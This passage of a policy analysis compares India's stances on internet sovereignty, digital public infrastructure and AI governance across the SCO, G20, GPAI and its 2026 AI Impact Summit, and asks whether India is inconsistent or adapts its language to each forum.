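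### Pakistan's chairmanship

Pakistan took over the SCO chair at Bishkek and will hold it until the 2027 summit, planned for Islamabad. According to CADE, Pakistan has made AI and information technology one of its priorities and proposed a "sovereign AI infrastructure and governance framework" for responsible and inclusive development. "Sovereign AI" usually means that a country controls the computers, data and models it relies on. It is unclear whether Pakistan wants each member to build its own systems or wants members to share some.

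India could easily endorse a general statement that every country should control its own AI, which is close to what it is trying to do at home. It would find it much harder to accept shared infrastructure from Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, especially if Chinese companies supplied the equipment. India can block such a plan or let the others proceed without it, as it did with the AI statement at Tianjin. It has not said publicly which it would choose.

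## How does India's stance in the SCO compare with its role in the G20 and GPAI?

In the SCO, India signs statements that give each state authority over the internet within its borders. In the G20 and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), it has signed texts that cite human rights and give companies, researchers and civil society a role. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the G20 and GPAI texts concern AI and digital public infrastructure rather than control of the internet. India's memberships show a clearer leaning, since it belongs to GPAI and a US-led coalition on chip supplies but not to China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

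### The G20 texts of 2023

India's presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, overlapped with its SCO chairmanship. China and Russia are the only other countries that belong to both groups.

The G20's digital ministers met in Bengaluru on 19 August 2023. Their *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023) describes digital public infrastructure (DPI) as "a set of shared digital systems that should be secure and interoperable". These systems should also give people fair access to services across society and respect human rights. UNDP called this the first description of DPI that a group of countries had adopted together.

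The ministers' examples are digital identity, digital payments and data sharing with consent. These match the main parts of India Stack, although the ministers name no Indian product in the passage. SCO leaders had left digital identity out of their digital statement six weeks earlier.

In September, the G20 leaders gave DPI its own section of their declaration. They welcomed a voluntary framework for building and running it, and India's plan for an online repository where countries can share their systems. But they agreed only to "take note" of India's proposed One Future Alliance, a voluntary scheme to help poorer countries fund DPI and train people to run it.

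On AI, the G20 leaders reaffirmed the group's 2019 principles and promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that takes account of risks. They also listed issues that governments must address, including human rights, transparency, fairness, human oversight and privacy. The SCO declaration India had signed two months earlier contained nothing on AI.

China and Russia accepted all of this. According to the ministers' document, every G20 member agreed to the whole text except the paragraph on the war in Ukraine. Russia rejected that paragraph, and China objected to discussing geopolitics at a digital ministers' meeting. Neither recorded a reservation about DPI.

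It is therefore unlikely that either country kept DPI out of the SCO statement because it disliked the idea, though both may have disliked the Indian label. The G20 ministers called DPI an "evolving concept" that countries could adapt and refer to "with different terminologies", so a government could accept the description and still use its own terms. Vaishnaw's appeal to SCO members to adopt India Stack made that harder.

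An objection could also have come from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Tajikistan or Uzbekistan, the five governments that backed the SCO statement but have no G20 seat. There is no evidence that Pakistan objected, though it may seem the most likely of the five to have done so.

Perhaps nobody objected to including digital public infrastructure (DPI) in the SCO's texts, and ordinary drafting explains its absence at least as well as a veto does. India put more work into the G20 text, with UNDP and the World Bank as partners, and it has not insisted on the term everywhere. DPI is missing from the GPAI declarations that ministers adopted in New Delhi in 2023 and 2024, and from the declaration of India's 2026 AI summit, which has only "robust digital infrastructure". The omission matters less in those texts because they are about AI, but India hosted all three meetings.

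### GPAI

India was one of GPAI's fifteen founding members in 2020, alongside the United States, Japan and the European Union. GPAI now has 46 member countries plus the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The OECD is a group of mostly rich democracies that publishes economic research and policy standards, and its secretariat supports GPAI.

India is the only SCO member in GPAI. New members must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, show an active role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights", be able to nominate experts and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members admit new ones by consensus, so India could block a Chinese application to GPAI, much as China can block an Indian proposal in the SCO.

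GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), which ministers adopted in New Delhi on 13 December 2023, reaffirms AI principles "rooted in democratic values and human rights" and praises GPAI as a multistakeholder initiative.

India, the incoming lead chair for 2024, had a more practical theme, which was fairer access to the computing power, data, algorithms and software that AI research requires. The ministers supported this, provided that projects complied with intellectual property and data protection law. India took a similar position in the SCO, a very different group, when it endorsed an "equal right" to develop and use AI at Tianjin in 2025.

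The same ministers had promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". Seven months later, again in New Delhi, they merged its work with the OECD's under the GPAI name. The OECD (2024) put the combined membership at 44. All members take part as equals, which matters to India because it does not belong to the OECD. The ministers also elected Serbia to succeed India as lead chair, according to GPAI (2024).

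This meeting took place in New Delhi on 3–4 July 2024, while SCO leaders were gathering in Astana. Under India's chairmanship, ministers committed to "an inclusive, multi-stakeholder approach" to AI. On 4 July, India joined a declaration in Astana supporting each country's right to manage the internet within its borders, as reported in TASS's *SCO countries to deepen cooperation in information security*.

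GPAI and the SCO differ just as much in their stated values. At Belgrade in December 2024, GPAI ministers cited individual liberty, democracy, the rule of law and human rights (GPAI, 2024). In July 2026, SCO foreign ministers cited sovereignty, territorial integrity and non-interference in internal affairs (SCO, 2026).

Neither group is as strict as these lists imply. In the Bishkek declaration, the SCO leaders reaffirm that human rights are universal but reject using them as a pretext for interfering in other countries. GPAI's council welcomed Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, as a new member in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, at a meeting that India hosted and Singapore and South Korea co-chaired. The statement from GPAI (2026) refers to "shared values" and the OECD's AI principles without mentioning democracy or human rights.

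GPAI's work also requires little of its members. The council plans to provide live data on AI computing capacity, a toolkit for policymakers and a wider catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

### The AI Impact Summit and Pax Silica

The GPAI council met alongside India's AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of global AI summits and the first in the Global South. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations adopted the summit's declaration on 21 February 2026, and three more soon joined, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The AI Impact Summit (2026) list on the Indian foreign ministry's website has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

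Eight of the SCO's ten members endorsed the Indian declaration: China, India, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Pakistan and Belarus did not, and it is unclear whether they declined or India did not ask them. All the SCO endorsers except India later joined the Chinese-led WAICO, so they evidently saw no conflict between endorsing the declaration and joining that organisation.

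India also won the support of the United States, Israel and Ukraine, which are not usual partners of Iran and Russia, partly because the declaration requires so little. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. Participants mostly "take note of" or "recognize" new projects, such as a charter on wider access to basic AI resources and a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) criticised the declaration for sidestepping how few countries and companies control the computing power, data and expertise behind advanced AI.

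Its language falls between that of GPAI and the SCO. Participants twice endorse multistakeholder cooperation, but they also promise to work together "while respecting national sovereignty". It does not mention human rights, and it uses "democratizing" to mean widening access to AI, not promoting a system of government. It is not clear that India needed to omit human rights to win over China and Russia, since both had accepted such wording in the G20. India has given no public reason for the omission.

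The summit also produced an example of the multistakeholder approach. Leading AI companies, including Indian ones, voluntarily committed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. The SCO declarations India has signed contain no comparable commitments from companies.

On the summit's fifth day, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition that aims to secure semiconductor supplies and build advanced manufacturing among allies. Its members already included Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel. Nolan describes its purpose as countering Chinese AI efforts. The Indian government's notice, Digital India's *India Joins Pax Silica at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), describes it more neutrally as cooperation with the United States to secure "the full technology stack" for an AI-driven economy.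 The notice mentions neither China nor any specific obligation.

Pax Silica is a selective group concerned with the chips that AI needs, which fits awkwardly with the "equal right" to AI that India had endorsed at Tianjin six months earlier. The two do not formally contradict each other, because a country can secure its own supplies without denying them to others. But if the coalition's members began coordinating restrictions on China, India would find the two positions much harder to reconcile.

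The table compares the four forums that issued joint texts. The term "legal force" needs some care in the SCO's case. The digital passages in the SCO's declarations mostly express views and intentions, with no penalty for a government that ignores them. However, the organisation's register lists the *Bishkek Declaration of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation’s Heads of State Council* (2019) as having "entered into force" on signature, a phrase that suggests a treaty.

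| Forum | Members | India's role | DPI wording | AI wording | Values cited | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCO | Ten states | Member since 2017; chair 2022–23 | At Astana in 2024 only, for financial inclusion | Equal right to AI (2025); safe, responsible use (2026) | Sovereignty, territorial integrity, non-interference | Political declarations |
| G20 | 19 countries, EU, African Union | President in 2023 | Agreed description and voluntary framework | 2019 principles; "pro-innovation" approach | Human rights, inclusion, privacy | Political declaration; voluntary frameworks |
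| GPAI | 46 countries, EU | Founding member; lead chair for 2024 | None in the New Delhi declarations | Human-centric, safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Democracy, rule of law, human rights | Political declarations; members adhere to a non-binding OECD Recommendation |
| AI Impact Summit | 90 countries and two organisations endorsed the text | Host in 2026 | None; "digital infrastructure" instead | Wider access; secure and trusted AI | Shared benefits, national sovereignty | Voluntary and non-binding |

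### Who governs the internet?

The SCO's internet clause was already in the 2022 Samarkand declaration, as Digital Watch's *Digital topics in Samarkand Declaration* shows, and India kept nearly the same wording when it took the chair. In the New Delhi text, each state's right applies only within its "national segment", while the 2026 Bishkek text refers simply to cyber sovereignty.

The later wording seems broader, but the difference may come from translation, since one text is an unofficial English version and the other is in Chinese. Both texts affirm that countries have equal rights over the internet, and neither gives companies, researchers or civil society a role.

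India's multistakeholder commitments concern digital development and AI, and they do not settle who may block a website or license an internet provider. The G20 ministers called for "global multistakeholder approaches" to funding digital public infrastructure (DPI) and building skills in poorer countries. GPAI and the AI Impact Summit applied the idea to AI.

Multistakeholder governance can also mean that a government consults companies and researchers or that it shares decisions with them. Consultation is compatible with cyber sovereignty because the government keeps the final decision, but sharing decisions is not. The texts India has signed outside the SCO require only consultation.

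The G20 leaders came closer to a direct clash when they recognised the importance of letting data flow across borders. But they added "while respecting applicable legal frameworks", which leaves room for national restrictions. India, China and Russia could all accept the sentence for that reason.

### Is India inconsistent, or does it adapt to each forum?

The case that India is inconsistent rests mainly on the texts it has signed. On the same day, it praised multistakeholder cooperation in New Delhi and signed a purely state-centred clause in Astana, so it looks as if it will sign whatever the other signatories prefer. Politeness does not easily explain its acceptance of the clause, because India is willing to reject whole SCO texts. In June 2025, it refused to sign the outcome document of a defence ministers' meeting in Qingdao because the text did not reflect its concerns about terrorism,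 according to The Wire (2026).

No prominent analyst seems to have made this charge specifically about India's internet commitments. Commentary on India in the SCO has focused on the BRI, terrorism and relations with China.

The other reading is that India adapts its language to each forum while keeping its options open. *As It Turns 25, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization Reflects the New World* (Umarov, 2026) similarly argues that friction between the great powers gives organisations like the SCO a role in the "strategic adaptation" of smaller powers caught between them. India is not a small power, so the argument applies only loosely. Sibal's remark about "bridging formulations" deals more directly with drafting, though it concerns SCO members in general and not the internet clause.

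The adaptation reading is more convincing, mainly because of the declaration from the AI summit India hosted. India had more influence over that text than over most others, and it put multistakeholder engagement and national sovereignty in the same paragraph. This suggests that India sees the two as compatible, with governments making the final decisions. The evidence is not conclusive, because a host that wants both the United States and China to sign has good reason to include language that appeals to each.

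The idea that India adapts to its surroundings explains its wording better than its choice of which groups to join. India joined the American-led Pax Silica in February 2026 but was absent when China founded WAICO in July. If India were only adapting, it might have joined both groups or neither.
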